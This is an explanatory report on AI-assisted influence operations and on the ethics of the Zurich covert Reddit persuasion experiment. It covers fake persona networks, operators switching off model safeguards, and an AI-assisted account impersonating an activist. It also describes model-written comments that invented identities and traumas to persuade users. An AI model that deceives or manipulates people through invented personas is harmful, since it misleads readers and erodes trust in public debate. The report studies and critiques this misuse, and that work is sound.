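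Jaidka and Ahmed found confirmation bias, the habit of dismissing evidence against one's own view, in 24.4% of the comments, although they describe it as especially prevalent. Four of the other seven biases they looked for were more common, and the most common was reliance on vivid examples, at 43.8%.

Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the comments that earned deltas with those that didn't. The invented experiences may have persuaded posters, or the citations may have mattered more, or the accounts may simply have replied quickly with long, polite arguments. Making that comparison within the archive could narrow down the explanation, but the software didn't assign personal stories at random, and a model may be more likely to invent one on topics where people are already easier to persuade.

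## What has been observed in influence operations

By December 2026, investigators had exposed many influence operations in which software wrote and posted messages, and several whose operators counted likes, views or comments. There is much less evidence that those counts were used to shape later messages. The evidence that exists comes from cases where people changed the messages by hand or a model was replying to someone in a conversation, or from a company's description of its own product.

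Investigators rarely see the whole feedback loop. An AI company can read what an operator asks its model to write, but according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), it loses sight of an operation once it goes live. A social media platform sees the posts and the responses, but not the instructions given to the model. If an operator checks engagement on Facebook in the morning and asks Claude for new posts in the afternoon, Meta and Anthropic each have only part of the evidence. Some operators may therefore have used audience responses to guide new posts without anyone being able to show it.

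### Before language models

The Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation whose staff posed as Americans around the 2016 election, tracked its audience by hand. A US indictment from February 2018 alleges that the agency recorded the size of its social media groups, how often its staff posted in them and the average number of comments per post, and that staff received feedback on how to improve their posts.

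Some of that feedback had little to do with the audience. In September 2016, an internal reviewer criticised the person running the Facebook group Secured Borders for posting too few attacks on Hillary Clinton. The reviewer was checking whether the posts followed instructions, and would presumably have wanted more attacks whether or not readers liked them.

### Software that chose when to comment

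In 2025, Anthropic described a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 fake personas on Facebook and X for several clients. Claude wrote comments and decided whether a persona should comment on, like, share or ignore someone else's post, based on the politics the operators had given that persona. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral.

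Software like this can react to people without learning from them. In the road tax example, an account could like every complaint about potholes and reply to every worry about cost, and its owner would still not know which replies won support. Anthropic described how Claude chose its actions but did not describe any learning from their results.

Leaked documents suggest that GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, had larger ambitions. According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), the company appears to use generative AI for covert campaigns aimed at Taiwan and Hong Kong. A Lawfare podcast with Vanderbilt University researchers describes its "Smart Propaganda System", which collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas. According to an opinion piece in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), GoLaxy's public platform works with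 DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model.

GoLaxy apparently had the steady supply of data that a feedback loop needs, but a company can collect the same data just to find and profile targets. A description of a system is also weaker evidence than a log of its use, especially if the description was partly written to impress customers. A log that included the responses to one persona's post and the instructions for its next post would reveal more about live persuasion testing.

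### IntelEye and the agent-run networks

The New York Times investigation *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, September 2026) reported that groups in Iran, China and Israel had handed whole networks of fake accounts to AI agents. The groups downloaded Chinese models that anyone can modify and, in most cases, switched off the models' safeguards. Hundreds of agents then opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts about politics and current events, and coordinated their messages. The reporters, who relied on security researchers and anonymous American officials, described the campaigns as crude.

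The most fully described case is IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation, which found that IntelEye built its agents on a DeepSeek model ahead of Israel's 2026 election. Maor Sellek, a co-founder, said that the company bought 10,000 social media accounts and gave the agents control of them, but that only about 1,000 worked. The agents posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. They also commented on other posts to boost engagement, which Sellek said was not very successful.

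Sellek denies that this was an influence campaign. He told the Times that IntelEye was doing defensive research to understand how people could misuse models with weak safeguards and to get better at detecting such misuse. That may have been the company's purpose, but a voter who read one of the accounts' posts about Netanyahu would still have seen what looked like another voter's opinion.

Arguing both sides fits the research explanation fairly well, since a company trying to swing the election would presumably have picked one. It would also fit a company preparing a product for clients of either party, or one comparing which side drew more engagement. Only the last would be live persuasion testing. The company's records could distinguish these explanations, because a detection study would track which accounts the platforms caught, while a persuasion test would track which messages people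 responded to and what the agents posted next. Without those records, it isn't clear what Sellek meant by success.

The Zurich researchers said they used their covert accounts for research, and a university committee had approved their study. A private company can run a similar experiment without asking anyone for approval.

Other fake accounts besides IntelEye's were active in the campaign. Ettinger (2026), in *Ben-Gvir’s secret online army?*, reports that the watchdog FakeReporter found more than 100 AI-generated profiles posing as Israelis. They promoted Otzma Yehudit, Itamar Ben-Gvir's far-right party, and attacked its rivals and allies. Because several covert networks were active alongside the real campaigns, nobody could attribute a change in the polls to any one of them without a control group.

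In October 2026, Schroeder and colleagues found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. This finding may seem to contradict the Times investigation, partly because the researchers define a swarm as adapting to its audience. The officials described automation at every stage, but an agent can open an account, write posts and coordinate them with other agents without learning anything from the people who read them.

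### Networks that Meta removed

Covert networks now routinely use generative AI. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) reports that every such network the company disrupted had used it in some form, from generating profile photos to automating the production of text, images and video. Meta says it was previously an occasional tactic of the best-resourced operators.

The most automated example was a network based in Israel that apparently worked for several clients. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts, which targeted audiences in eight countries, including France, Togo and Iran. The operators called their method "Mother-Child". A main account posed as a local news source, religious organisation or activist group. Clusters of automated accounts then used AI to write relevant comments under its posts, which made the posts look popular and helped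 them reach more people. About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the network's Instagram accounts.

Meta concludes that AI is becoming part of automated systems that can "produce, adapt, and distribute content" with little human effort. Its example may support only a narrow sense of "adapt". The Israeli network's software tailored each comment to the post above it, but Meta doesn't describe it changing later comments in response to readers' reactions.

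A Russian network came closer to measuring opinion by combining propaganda with polling. ANO Dialog, an organisation founded by Moscow's city government, worked on the campaign with a Russian public relations firm. The surveys often contained emotionally charged, leading questions, and the operators advertised the results as trustworthy statistics. They disguised the surveys aimed at Moldova as the work of a fictitious research institute. In the United States, the network placed favourable articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a representative of Russia's president, on pay-to-publish websites while distributing surveys on whether Americans viewed him positively.

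Asking people what they think of Dmitriev, a Russian official, measures persuasion better than counting likes, but it shows whether the articles had any effect only if the operators also know what similar people thought without reading them. People who answer an online survey about him may be unusually interested in him, and a leading question can shift their answers by itself. Meta doesn't say whether the network used the answers to change its articles, so it is unclear whether this was live persuasion testing or polling alongside a campaign.

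Reach varied widely between the networks. One group of Russian operators invented a think tank called the International Burke Institute, with AI-generated analysts who appeared in videos. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the company banned ChatGPT accounts that promoted the institute. According to Meta, the network spent about $6,400 on advertisements and had roughly 200 followers for its Facebook Pages and 200 on Instagram, or $16 or more per follower. Another network, run from France and Spain and probably on behalf of Russians, spent about $21,400 and had some 184,200 followers for its Pages, or about 12 cents each. Some of those followers may be fake or may have arrived without seeing an advertisement. Even so, a gap of more than a hundredfold is far larger than the gains that usually come from testing a message's wording.

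### What the operators in Anthropic's report measured

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine influence operations that used Claude. A commercial platform aimed at Malaysia most resembled a tool for live persuasion testing. Anthropic linked it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul company. The platform ran about 1,000 fake accounts on X and used census data and millions of voter records to profile voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The operators also used Claude to build dashboards that tracked likes and views.

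The platform produced many of those views itself. It had a setting for the number of artificial views each target should receive, and its operators requested a million for the prime minister's account. If a post had 5,000 real views on top of a million artificial ones, a better version that doubled the real views would raise the total by only about 0.5%. Operators could record the artificial views separately and subtract them, but some real readers may have seen the post only because the artificial views made it look popular. The remaining count would therefore still be a poor measure of how well the wording worked.

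The operation in the Central African Republic had a working feedback loop that did not include the audience. A Russian-speaking operator there used Claude to write scripts and posts for the radio station Radio Lengo Songo. According to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner created and funded the station. The operation scored its employees' articles against set criteria, some of them political, and asked Claude which employees to keep and which to dismiss. The scores measured how well the writing served the operation's politics and could change who wrote the next broadcast.

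Other operations were poorly designed for learning from audience reactions. One person in rural Bangladesh ran a program that asked Claude for batches of content supporting the Awami League, a party out of power since 2024, each with 15 headlines, three false news stories and 15 image descriptions. Another program scheduled the resulting videos on YouTube weeks or months ahead, so new comments couldn't influence the videos already queued unless someone replaced them. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories, or about 100 batches.

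A French advertising agency, LKM Company, ran about 70 fake news websites that published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Its software sometimes rewrote the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences. Unlike in an A/B test, readers were not randomly assigned to a version. If the left-wing version drew more readers than the right-wing one, the agency couldn't have known whether the wording was better or the left-wing audience was more interested in the subject.

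In Kenya, an operator asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 posts praising the energy minister or attacking the opposition, and used the same template to promote shops. The operator chose the talking points before involving Claude. The wording varied to make the campaign look like the opinions of 50 people, although such variety would also be useful for testing which wording works best.

In an operation aligned with the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, operators had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate the activist's style and hold live conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators then used about 52,000 archived messages from these conversations to profile dozens of people in Iran.

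The operation used feedback from its audience in a narrow sense, because each of Claude's replies depended on what the contact had just written. The operators could also have used the profiles to decide what to say next. Anthropic does not describe the operators comparing different arguments or checking whether anyone had changed their mind, which they would have needed to do to learn what persuaded people.

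AI agents can run a complete feedback loop when the result is easy to read. In an unrelated espionage case in the same report, agents checked whether security products had flagged a Russian group's malware, and revised the malware if so. Persuasion has no similarly quick yes-or-no test, because clicks arrive quickly but are weak evidence of opinion, and a change of mind usually leaves no record.

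### False fronts and internal reports

Several of Anthropic's cases involved office work as much as propaganda. Iranian state institutions used Claude to write manuals, design personas and plan when to amplify posts. An operator working for United Arab Emirates officials used it to prepare briefings for senior officials alongside a network of about 300 social media accounts.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a similar pattern in the two operations the company exposed in October 2026. One, which OpenAI named Dark Clark, was a Russian operation in Latin America. It ran a supposed research organisation called the Social Research Center (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Local employees did research for the centre in good faith, apparently unaware that Russians controlled it, and much of what it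 published seems to have been their own work. The operators, who mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation, also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents.

The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use its models to create material for the campaign.

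The other operation was Iranian. It invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). It also used ChatGPT for mass commenting. An operator could learn which stories to pitch by seeing which articles editors accept or reject, but readers might react quite differently from editors.

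In June 2026, OpenAI said that operators of Chinese origin in an earlier operation were "testing narratives" about data centres in the United States, where many people already worried about energy prices. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes how the accounts used ChatGPT to write posts, code for managing several platforms, and work reports. "Testing" here meant trying out a theme, and OpenAI does not describe the operators comparing versions of a message and keeping the best. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI, which has sought money for its own data centres, is not a neutral observer of this debate.

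### Selling a closed loop

The clearest claim to have automated the whole trial-and-error loop comes from Doublespeed, an American marketing start-up funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It sells campaigns by AI-generated influencers on sites such as TikTok. The company says in its marketing that its software analyses which posts do well and uses the best ones as training data for the next. In December 2025, 404 Media reported that a hacker had broken into the company's systems, exposing hundreds of TikTok accounts. Many of the accounts promoted products without disclosing that the posts were advertisements.

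If Doublespeed's description is accurate, the company is covertly testing persuasion on live audiences, using engagement as a proxy. It is unclear how much learning from past posts improves the results. Meta's advertising trial found a 6.7% relative gain in clicks from a model trained on millions of comparisons, and a start-up with hundreds of accounts has far less data. To show an effect, Doublespeed would have to randomly assign some accounts to a version of the software that doesn't learn from past posts.

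The accounts advertised products, but the same method would work for a candidate or a road tax. Commercial and political work already overlap. Anthropic says that advertising or marketing firms ran two of the nine operations it describes alongside their ordinary business. The Kenyan operator's template could be reused by changing only the subject.

### How investigators grade reach

Investigators often grade operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, now OpenAI's principal investigator of influence operations, published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. It has six categories:

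- **One:** the messages stay in one community on one platform.
- **Two:** they appear on several platforms without spreading beyond the original communities, or reach several communities on one platform.
- **Three:** they spread to new communities on several platforms.
- **Four:** media outlets outside social media pick them up.
- **Five:** celebrities or other prominent people repeat them.
- **Six:** they lead to a policy response or other concrete action, or include a call for violence.

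OpenAI put Dark Clark in Category Five, the highest grade it had given to an operation it disrupted. Anthropic's highest grade was Category Four, for the Central African operation. The table lists the main cases, with investigators' grades where they exist.

| Operation and operator | What software did | Response measured | Did the response change the messages? | Reach or effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
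| Internet Research Agency, Russia | Little of the writing | Comments, group size | Staff received feedback, partly on other matters | No detected effect on opinion |
| Persona service for several clients, 2025 | Wrote comments, chose when to engage | None described | No evidence | Contact with tens of thousands of accounts, nothing viral |
| GoLaxy, China | Collected data, built profiles and personas | Social media data | Unknown | Unknown |
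| IntelEye, Israel | Ran about 1,000 accounts | Probably engagement | Unknown | Not very successful, according to the company |
| Mother-Child network, Israel | Wrote and posted comments | None described | No evidence | About 248,000 Instagram followers |
| ANO Dialog's polling campaign, Russia | Some use of generative AI | Opinion surveys | Unknown | About 8,000 followers of its Pages |
| Malaysian platform, Turkish company | Ran about 1,000 accounts, rewrote news | Likes and views, many of them artificial | No evidence | Category Two |
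| Awami League fake news, Bangladesh | Wrote stories and scheduled videos | None described | No evidence | Category Three |
| Mojahedin-aligned network | Impersonated an activist in conversations | Replies | Yes, within a conversation | Category Two |
| Dark Clark, Russia | Mainly wrote internal reports | Media coverage, as reported by operators | No evidence | Category Five |
| Doublespeed, United States | Generated influencers and their posts | Engagement | Yes, according to the company | No independent measurement |

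A high grade means that a message travelled far, not that it persuaded anyone. A false story that appears on national television belongs in Category Four even if no viewer believes it. The Central African operation received its grade largely because it broadcast every day on a friendly radio station, so it didn't have to persuade an independent newsroom to carry its message.

Investigators also apply the scale differently. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, although it found no evidence that the material reached an audience beyond those channels and platforms. That sounds more like Category Two under Nimmo's definitions. Low grades can also be misleading, because a company may have banned an operation before it had time to find an audience.

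The scale is also of limited use for studying live persuasion testing because it gives one grade to a whole operation, so it can't show whether the tenth message did better than the first.

The Clemson researchers' study of Storm-1516 measures reach more precisely, using each story's share of the conversation about Zelenskyy, which averaged about 8%. Linvill explains in Jackson and Hendrix that the operators first invent a story and place it online, then use influencers to introduce it to people likely to believe it, and finally let those people spread it. The 11 stories in the study were all well documented. A story that nobody repeated would be less likely to be documented, so the average for everything the operation released may be lower.

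### Why operators' success reports are weak evidence

Dark Clark's operators told their superior that news outlets had picked up their false stories. Anyone can check whether an article appeared, but showing that the operation caused it is much harder. For example, a contractor working for the road tax campaign might report that 12 local articles mentioned rising repair costs. If the council published new cost estimates that week, most of the articles would probably have appeared without the contractor.

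The people who write such reports also want to keep their jobs or contracts. An operator who releases 20 stories has an incentive to describe the one that spread furthest and leave out the rest. Even if that story's figures are accurate, they are a poor guide to how the next one will do, because of the winner's curse. In the Malaysian case, a dashboard showed figures in the millions for one official's account. Anthropic could not verify them, and the platform's seller had an interest in large numbers.

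Internal reports can still show what an operation rewards. If a superior asks about press coverage, the staff will look for stories that newspapers print. If a client pays for views, the staff will produce views, including artificial ones. Either incentive could create a feedback loop that works well but has little to do with persuading the public.

### More propaganda, but not clearly more persuasion

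DiResta argues that generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of influence campaigns, but leaves open whether those campaigns change public opinion. The evidence that it raises quantity is strong. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in *Cheap Tricks*, a report from the research company Graphika, found that AI had increased the speed and scale of production. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it adopted AI. The site published more articles after the change, and in a survey experiment they were about as persuasive as the older ones.

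Larger output has not reliably brought a larger audience. OpenAI said in 2024 that the operations it had exposed did not seem to have gained meaningful engagement or reach from using its models. Two years later, most of the content Anthropic found still drew little or no authentic engagement. The widest real reach came through state media, including radio, satellite and television. Dark Clark, which used ChatGPT mostly for paperwork and also relied on real researchers and news outlets, received the highest grade of any operation discussed here.

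The campaigns may still have persuaded some people. None of the investigations compared people who saw the messages with a randomly chosen group who didn't, so they would not have measured even a real shift in opinion. Small effects could also matter in a close election. American officials also worry that the campaigns will become more effective. In *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026), Senator Mark Warner says that AI tools can help foreign operators work out how to improve their interference. When the article appeared in October 2026, it was unclear whether foreign operators were using AI this way against the midterm elections.

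The lack of an audience may explain why so few operations seem to have learned from one. Even an operator who tolerates frequent mistakes needs hundreds of readers to test each version. LKM's software could write thousands of articles, but if hardly anyone read them, the agency had almost nothing to learn from. Operators with their own radio stations or 248,000 followers have enough people to run useful tests, so they are better placed to learn from audience reactions than operators who merely have more accounts.

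## What ethics review should cover

University researchers who want to experiment on people usually have to justify their plans to an ethics committee first (called an institutional review board at American universities). The operators of influence campaigns face no such check. The Zurich researchers' committee warned them about two of the problems that later caused the outcry, but they went ahead without solving either.

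### How the study passed review

The ethics committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the study in April 2024, seven months before the accounts began posting. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the study was one of four in a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules.

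The researchers could not have followed the last piece of advice and still run their planned study, because r/changemyview bans undisclosed AI-generated comments. They did not tell users or moderators about the study until they had finished collecting data. A university spokesperson said that the committee only makes recommendations, which have no legal force, and that researchers are responsible for their own projects. Yet when the researchers wrote to the moderators, they said the university's review board had approved the study and quoted an approval number, which would lead most people to assume the board could have rejected it.

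The researchers also did not consult the committee before switching from values-based to personalised arguments, according to the moderators' announcement in AI Incident Database. They had told the moderators about a provision for group applications, which lets a team apply before settling the details of each study. The moderators thought this provision was open to abuse.

The switch to profiling may not have broken any rule. The University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), a guide for applicants, allows a group application to cover several studies for up to four years. Researchers need to apply again only if a change turns a "no" on the committee's self-assessment checklist into a "yes". The checklist includes a question about whether people will take part without knowing it. For a covert study of values-based arguments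 the answer was already "yes", so it didn't change when the researchers began guessing each poster's age, ethnicity and politics. If the same rule applied in 2024, a committee could have learned of the profiling only if another answer changed or the researchers chose to mention it.

### From disclosure to withdrawal

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025 and asked to tell the forum's members about the experiment and explain it. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) quotes a moderator who says the negative reaction surprised the researchers. The moderators complained to the university and asked for, among other things, an apology, a review of how the study was approved, and a rule that researchers must get moderators' permission before experimenting on a forum.

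The university replied that it had investigated carefully and given the principal investigator a formal warning. The committee promised stricter scrutiny and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments. However, the university judged that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the risks had been minimal and the insights were important. The committee had no legal power to stop publication in any case.

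The moderators told the forum's users about the experiment on 26 April. Two days later Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit banned the accounts and said it was considering legal action. Lee did not say publicly what the company would demand.

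Within days the researchers decided not to publish. They apologised and said they had permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. One of them told a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats, so it is understandable that they have remained anonymous. But this means that nobody outside the university can ask them about the posts missing from their analysis.

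The University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026) includes a question on whether a project might conflict with the norms of the community or online platform it studies. Researchers don't always have to follow those norms, but they must weigh and justify any departure. An older checklist from the Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät (2022), with the same title and closely matching wording, has no such question.

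The newer checklist is weaker in another respect. The 2026 version only recommends that anyone who answers "yes" to one of the main questions apply to the committee, whereas the 2022 version required it.

### The researchers' case that the risk was low

The researchers defended themselves in a series of Reddit comments, saying that a person had checked every comment the accounts posted and that none advocated anything harmful. According to Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, they also called the number of comments negligible. The accounts posted about 10 to 15 a day on a forum that receives about 7,000, or roughly 0.2%.

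The human check could not have caught the most criticised comments, because the researchers' own instructions allowed them. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, quotes a prompt that told the model not to lie about facts and real events but let it "make up a persona" with past experiences. One account invented a Hispanic wife whose parents came from El Salvador, along with her relatives' immigration histories and voting habits. A reviewer also could not have known who would read a comment from an account posing as an abuse survivor, or what that reader had been through.

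Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, doubts that the study was low-risk. In the Horizons interview *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Hurst says that such a study should expose people only to the risks of daily life, and that posing as a trauma therapist probably goes beyond them. Hurst concedes that a committee might not have foreseen this. However, a committee that had read the instruction about personas would have had strong reason to expect something like it.

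The share of comments is also a poor measure of the harm to a forum that depends on trust. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether users would still believe they were talking to people. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado argued in the same article that the users' reactions were themselves evidence of harm.

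A committee should have counted people's distress among the study's risks, even if it came from learning about the experiment and not from the comments themselves. The researchers always intended to reveal the experiment, as research ethics generally requires, so the distress was a foreseeable result.

### Whether the knowledge was worth it

The researchers also argued that the subject was too important to leave untested. They said existing studies of AI persuasion took place in artificial settings, often with paid participants. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, accepts that high social value can sometimes justify deception but regards informed consent as a cornerstone of ethical research.

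The moderators replied that the experiment showed nothing new. Christian Tarsney, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, said laboratory experiments had already found AI to be more persuasive than most people. This reply doesn't settle the question, because only tests outside the laboratory can show whether those results hold there.

A stronger objection is that this experiment was a poor test. The researchers discarded more than half of the posts, used an unsuitable human baseline and had too few comments to compare their methods reliably. An ethics committee could have noticed most of this from the plan. People who never agreed to take part have an especially strong claim not to be used in a study that can't answer its question.

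### Whether consent would have spoiled the test

The researchers argued mainly that "an unaware setting was necessary", because people who have agreed to an experiment don't behave as they would if they didn't know someone was trying to persuade them.

That argument doesn't apply well to r/changemyview, because people who post there are asking others to persuade them. But they didn't know that software had written some of the replies or that those replies were part of a study.

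Researchers can obtain informed consent without telling participants whether they are talking to a person or a model, as they did in the experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They didn't ask participants to guess, because many would take part in several conversations and the question might have made them suspicious. Velez and colleagues also hid the topic, giving only a general warning about persuasion.

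Researchers can obtain consent even when the content is false. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a model argued for conspiracy theories. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned that the information might be inaccurate. Before leaving, everyone who received these arguments went through a debriefing that corrected the false claims.

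Experiments on recruited participants lose some realism. People who know they are in a study may read more carefully or try to be agreeable, and those who sign up for paid research may differ from those who argue on Reddit for fun. Researchers could reduce the problem by asking forum members months ahead for permission to include them in an experiment at an unannounced time. Members would then be behaving normally, or close to it, when the comments arrived.

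Studying only people who sign up would shrink the sample. If one poster in ten had signed up, the Zurich researchers would have collected about 12 usable results a month instead of 120, and would have needed more than three years to reach 478. They could have recruited on several forums or accepted a less precise answer. Volunteers might also be unusually open-minded, but random assignment would still allow a fair comparison among them.

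Researchers can also label the accounts discreetly. For *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025), researchers posted in Reddit communities using bots whose profiles identified them as research accounts. The comments themselves carried no label, and the researchers acknowledge that some people probably never noticed. A profile label lets suspicious users check, but it doesn't mean that they have consented to the study.

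Most of these designs would have needed the moderators' help, and the moderators say they would have refused the study as it was. They do cooperate with other researchers, and they list studies the forum has taken part in. Their refusal would have ruled out an experiment on r/changemyview, but researchers could still have tried to answer the question with consent on another forum or one they built.

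One clear advantage of a covert experiment is still that it can show whether people notice automated accounts without being prompted. The Zurich study was poorly suited to measuring this because the forum's rules appear to discourage accusing others of being bots.

### Earlier experiments without consent

Researchers had run covert experiments online for more than a decade. The best known is the emotional contagion study that Adam Kramer of Facebook published with two academics in 2014. For a week in 2012, Facebook's software withheld some emotional posts from the news feeds of 689,003 users. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words in their own posts, by about 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers treated users' acceptance of Facebook's terms as consent.

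Several later experiments tested whether a reply could discourage abuse on Twitter, now X. Munger, who later criticised the Zurich study's methods, ran one in 2017. Dominik Hangartner and colleagues published a larger one in 2021, and in 2024 Dominik Bär, Abdurahman Maarouf and Stefan Feuerriegel tried replies written by a language model. Computer scientists at the University of Minnesota tested the volunteers and employees who maintain the Linux operating system by sending them deliberately flawed code changes.

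| Experiment | People tested | Deception | What they received | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2014 | Ordinary users | Hidden changes to the news feed | Real posts, with some withheld | Tiny change in emotional wording |
| Munger, 2017 | White men who had used a racist slur to harass others | Invented owners, shown as white or Black | One short rebuke | Fewer slurs after a rebuke from a white man with many followers |
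| Hangartner and colleagues, 2021 | 1,350 users who had posted xenophobic messages | Researchers' accounts posed as ordinary users | A short reply using empathy, humour or a warning | Empathy cut new xenophobic posts by 0.1 SD over four weeks; no consistent effect from the others |
| Bär and colleagues, 2024 | 2,664 users who had posted hateful messages | No notice of the experiment | A standard reply or one written by a language model | A standard warning reduced hate speech; tailored AI replies did not and may have backfired |
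| University of Minnesota, 2020–21 | Linux maintainers | False names and hidden flaws | Changes to the code | Evidence that flawed code could pass review |

None of these researchers asked for consent to the particular experiment, so the Zurich study was not unusual in that respect. But most of the Twitter messages were short and written in advance, so a committee could read every one of those before the experiment started. When a model writes something new for each person, a committee can review only the instructions. The Twitter users had also been abusing people, whereas the posters on r/changemyview had asked for a good-faith argument. Munger's accounts had false identities too, but unlike the Zurich accounts, they did not tell stories about rape or family life.

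Amy Bruckman of Georgia Tech, who has studied online communities for more than two decades, called the Zurich experiment the worst violation of internet research ethics she had ever seen, "no contest". Fiesler thought Reddit users were angrier than Facebook users had been because the experiment "felt a lot more personal".

The Minnesota case shows how badly a committee can misjudge who is at risk, since much of the harm fell on people the experiment had never tested. The university's review board decided that the project was not research on human subjects, presumably because its stated subject was the process of reviewing code. The researchers said they pointed out each flaw before anyone could add it to Linux. But when the experiment became widely known in 2021, a senior maintainer stopped accepting contributions from anyone at the university, and volunteers spent weeks rechecking its earlier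 work. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

Debriefing has been uneven too. Facebook's users learned about the experiment from the published paper and the news coverage. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) describes automated Reddit accounts, some posing as people, that gave awards to users. The researchers did not ask for consent. They planned to announce the experiment afterwards in a public post rather than in private messages, because users would be unlikely to remember an award.

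That reasoning is plausible for an award, but less so for an argument that changed someone's mind. The Zurich researchers could have replied to each comment to say that a language model wrote it and that the personal story was invented.

### When a committee may waive consent

American researchers can sometimes get permission to skip consent. The Common Rule, which governs research on people that US federal agencies fund or conduct, allows a review board to waive it if five conditions hold:

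- The study poses no more than minimal risk, roughly the risk of daily life or a routine examination.
- The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
- If they use identifiable private information, they could not practicably use an anonymous version.
- The waiver will not harm participants' rights or welfare.
- Where appropriate, the researchers will give participants more information afterwards.

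The rule also exempts some brief and harmless behavioural experiments from most of its requirements, but only if participants agree in advance to take part. If the researchers plan to mislead participants, they must also agree in advance to be misled. The Zurich study would not have qualified for this exemption, so an American board would have had to consider whether it met the conditions for a waiver.

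Hurst lists similar conditions for waiving consent: the risk is low, no other method is available, the study is expected to produce enough knowledge, and a debriefing lets people withdraw their data. Hurst adds that researchers who study a community need permission from whoever is responsible for it, such as a school's administration. By this standard, researchers studying r/changemyview need permission from its moderators.

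By these standards, the Zurich study's case for a waiver was weak. The invented traumas make it hard to defend the claim that the risk was minimal, and experiments that hid AI partners among people who had consented to take part undermine the claim that there was no alternative. The researchers planned a debriefing, but they went through the moderators, who waited for the university's response before telling anyone. Users learned of the experiment 40 days after the researchers disclosed it to the moderators, and about five months after the first of them took part.

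Swiss law probably did not require anyone to apply such conditions. According to the University of Zurich's *UZH Policy on the Ethical Review of Research Projects Involving Human Subjects* (2018), the Human Research Act covers research on diseases and on the structure and functioning of the human body. An experiment in which researchers secretly use automated accounts to argue with hundreds of people about politics generally does not need approval from a cantonal ethics commission, although a questionnaire about stress and heart attacks does.

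Universities can fill the gap with their own rules. Under the Zurich policy, researchers can request an internal review when a study involves deception or unaware participants, and funders and publishers often require one. According to the University of Lucerne's *Ethics Board*, the university's regulations apply to all human science research by its members that processes personal data or causes psychological stress, unless the Human Research Act already covers it.

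The Zurich faculty's 2025 guide requires researchers to explain any deception as soon as they finish collecting data. If they collected the data covertly, they must then get each participant's explicit written consent to use it. The guide gives hidden sound and video recordings as examples, so it isn't certain how the committee would apply the consent rule to Reddit comments. Applied literally, it would have required the researchers to write to every poster and drop those who refused or never answered.

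### What the usual conditions miss

Standard review concentrates on the person in the experiment. On r/changemyview that person was the poster, but everyone else could also read the comments, and the moderators had to deal with the consequences. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) lists three other parties that the researchers failed: the marginalised people whom the accounts impersonated, the forum as a place for civil debate, and other researchers who depend on public trust.

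Communities may object even when researchers only read their posts. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes the retraction of a paper on experiences of schizophrenia. The researchers had collected and anonymised posts from a Reddit forum without asking for consent, and members complained.

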